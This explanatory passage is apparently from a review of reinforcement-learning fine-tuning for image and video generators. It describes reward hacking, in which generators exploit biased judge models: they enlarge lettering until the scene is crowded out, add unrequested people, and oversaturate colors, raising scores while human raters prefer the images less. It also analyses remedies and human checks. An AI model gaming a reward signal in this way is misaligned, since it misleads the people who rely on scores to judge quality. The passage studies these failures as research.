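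In several other studies, people did rate the results. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev to draw requested text, with a text recognizer as the judge. They used both Flow-GRPO and their own method, GDRO, which learns from images the original generator drew in advance. For each of 20 images, 21 people compared four versions and picked the best or declared a tie.

| Generator | Recognizer's score | Votes for best quality | Votes for best match to the prompt |
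|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 0.58 | 33.1% | 26.7% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier version | 0.87 | 17.9% | 16.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later version | 0.95 | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.8% | 33.1% |

As the recognizer's score rose under Flow-GRPO, people liked the images less. The generator learned to make text large and straight, which is easier for a recognizer to read, until the lettering crowded out the rest of the scene. When people judged only the accuracy of the text, 83% of votes were for a tie among the trained versions, so the rise in score from 0.87 to 0.95 apparently made little visible difference to spelling. The two Flow-GRPO versions may have split some votes because they look alike, and 20 images is a small sample. But GDRO reached the same score as the earlier Flow-GRPO version and got about twice as many votes, so the recognizer's score alone can't show whether the images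 have become worse.

This fits the earlier finding that a recognizer's reward greatly improved English lettering. The lettering can improve while everything around it gets worse.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, found the same problem with Stable Diffusion 3. Training the model with Flow-GRPO against PickScore, a judge trained on people's choices between images, raised the model's score from 21.70 to 22.82, but expert raters thought the image quality was lower than before training. With a text recognizer as the judge, both quality and beauty declined.

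The pattern also appears in video. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025), Ye, Zheng and colleagues trained the video generator Cosmos2.5 for 256 rounds with two standard methods, one of them at two settings. People then compared videos from the trained and original versions without knowing which was which. The trained versions won 4% to 8% of comparisons and lost 32% to 84%, with the rest tied. Their videos were often blurry or had garish colors.

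Some of the same side effects appear with different judges. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained on HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, was given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. It added a person the prompt didn't ask for and still got a high score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also describes unrequested people, along with a drift toward anime.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

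A judge doesn't need a strong bias to cause this. Flow-GRPO and similar methods compare the images in a group drawn for one prompt, and they convert each score r into an advantage, which determines how hard training pushes toward or away from that image:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If four images score 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If they score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, the advantages are the same. So if a judge gives four images almost equal scores, but slightly higher ones to images with brighter colors, training pushes the generator toward bright colors as hard as if the differences were large.

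*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the reward hacking it reports to this step, including oversaturated images with one judge and unnaturally dark ones with another. It instead has a judge compare every pair of images in the group and uses each image's share of wins as its reward. This should reduce the effect of random differences in scores, but it can't remove a consistent bias. If a judge always prefers the brighter of two similar images, the brightest image in a group of similar ones will win every comparison.

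He et al. removed the division by the standard deviation. With a text recognizer as the judge, this recovered about half the loss in a separate measure of beauty, so the division explains only part of the problem.

### What the remedies require

| Remedy | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Combined rewards | Several judges with different biases, and a weight for each | Doesn't help with defects that all of them miss |
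| Specialist judge | Labeled examples of a known defect | Doesn't cover other defects |
| Updating the judge | New human labels or good reference images | Can inherit the limits of the new data |
| Limit on drift | The starting model or suitable training images, and a well-chosen strength | Can block good changes as well as bad ones |
| Human spot checks | People's time, repeatedly | Small samples miss small changes |

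Combined rewards work best when one judge detects defects that another misses. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), training on GenEval's object checks led to missing or simplified backgrounds, and adding HPS brought back richer scenes. But the rewards are hard to weight. When Mao and colleagues combined PickScore with a text recognizer, the recognizer's score rose as much as when they used it alone, while PickScore ended slightly below its starting level. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), Ba, Zhang and colleagues designed a training method to balance four judges, but only 17% of its images improved according to all four.

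Ba and colleagues also use GPT-4o to check for early signs of collapse. When it detects them, the system drops the judge responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. People preferred the resulting images nearly 80% of the time. However, the researchers first had to collect examples of the defects associated with each judge, so this method also depends on knowing the defects in advance.

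Updating the judge addresses a different problem, which is that the generator's images gradually become unlike those the judge learned from. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that as a generator trained, the typical spread of HPSv3's scores within a group shrank from 1.07 to 0.82, partly because the images themselves became more alike. The researchers built a new judge using 212,000 human comparisons of images from a recent generator. They started with about 309,000 and discarded those where a VLM and the old HPSv3 both disagreed with the human. This removes careless labels, but it probably also removes some comparisons where a person saw a defect that both models missed, which are the most useful examples for teaching a judge to catch such defects.

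Mao and colleagues' method needs no new human labels. When the generator's images start to score higher than a set of good reference images, the method retrains the judge to prefer the references. With PickScore as the judge, the resulting generator scored about the same as one trained with Flow-GRPO, but raters preferred its image quality 70% of the time. Some of this gain may come from the references, which came from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. Image quality was still somewhat worse than before training. The method can't retrain a text recognizer, so the researchers combined the recognizer's reward with one for resembling the references.

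Limits on drift are the easiest remedy because they require no new judge. The usual limit is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The table shows how this penalty affected Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in tests by He and colleagues, with a text recognizer as the judge. Training did not use HPSv3, and only GARDO rewarded diversity.

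| Training | Recognizer's score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No limit | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| KL limit, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

The limit protected the images but slowed the improvement in text. In a separate counting test, training raised accuracy from 28% to 77% without a limit, but only to 41% with a strong one. The right strength also varies by task. In *GDRO*, a setting that worked well for object prompts led to collapse when the task was drawing text.

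GARDO, the method He and colleagues propose, applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that its judge ranks much higher than two other judges do. It also periodically resets the starting point and gives extra weight to high-scoring images that differ from the others in their group. Without that extra weight, diversity fell to 19.9 and HPSv3 to 9.22. GARDO kept nearly all the improvement in text, but it relies on the other judges to detect defects, so an image with a sixth finger won't stand out if all three judges miss errors in hands.

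Ye and colleagues found that a KL limit can fail even when the measured drift stays small. The starting model has to estimate how unusual the new generator's half-finished images are, and its estimates become unreliable once those images differ from its training data. They instead keep training the generator on real or previously generated videos while also training it on the reward. People preferred the resulting videos to the original generator's 32% of the time, preferred the original's 16% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

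Human spot checks are the only remedy in the table that can reveal a defect nobody expected. The sample can be small if the damage is large. In the example with the waving woman, inspecting about 16 images from before training and 16 from after would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in malformed hands from 21% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 35% would take about 160 of each.

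A test of whether training improved a generator has to include the generator before training. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), eight people compared images from three training methods on 30 prompts and chose the new method 51% of the time. The paper presents this as a sign that the method's gains in reward are real. But the comparison didn't include the starting model, so the new method may have made the images worse, only less so than the other two methods did.

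Another model can't fully replace people in these checks. In *GDRO*, UnifiedReward's rating of how well images matched GenEval prompts kept rising as the images turned into nearly flat drawings, because the prompts mentioned only the objects. Its style ratings did fall.

### When an imperfect judge still helps

Training on a flawed judge often improves a generator. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) used ImageReward as the judge, and people preferred the resulting images to those of every baseline. Unified models also improved by training on their own unreliable judgments.

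The standard methods did better in Ye and colleagues' larger experiments than in their first test. In the larger experiments, they tuned each standard method more carefully and compared it with their own method in eight settings. One standard method did better against theirs than the untrained generator did in seven of the eight settings, and the other did so in five, though several of the differences were small.

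The length of training can matter as much as the choice of judge. Ba and colleagues trained a generator with CLIP as the only judge, although CLIP agreed with human preferences just 60% of the time. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, while the scores from two judges of human preference had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, but the other two scores were down 2.8% and 4.4%. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* likewise reports that its reward and a separate measure of quality rose together at first, before the separate measure stalled or fell.

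Random mistakes by the judge do little harm beyond slowing training, mainly because training averages over many images. In the notation used earlier, a judge accepts a share a of good images and a share b of bad ones. If it gives 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, good images score a on average and bad ones score b. How strongly training favors good images then depends on a − b, so even a judge that misses many defects can help.

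Systematic errors are different from random ones. Suppose 70% of a generator's images are good, and two judges both have a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. The first judge makes its mistakes at random. The second also rejects good images at random, but it accepts every bad image of one kind, such as those with a sixth finger, and rejects all other bad images. Both judges would filter the starting generator's images equally well.

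Under He and colleagues' formula with β = 0.1, 99.9% of images are good after training on the first judge, but only 74% are after training on the second. With a weaker limit, β = 0.02, the shares are almost 100% and 5%. The second judge always gives images with a sixth finger a score of 1, slightly above the 0.9 average for good images, so these images make up most of the output as the limit weakens.

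A judge's blind spot is therefore harmless only if training can't raise the score by producing more of the defects the judge misses. A judge that ignores hands won't make them worse if the images it prefers have malformed hands no more often than the rest. That is hard to know in advance, and many of the mistakes described in earlier sections, such as counting six fingers as five, are far from random. Measuring a and b once, before training, wouldn't distinguish the two judges in the example. Someone would have to measure b again on images from the partly trained generator to tell them apart.
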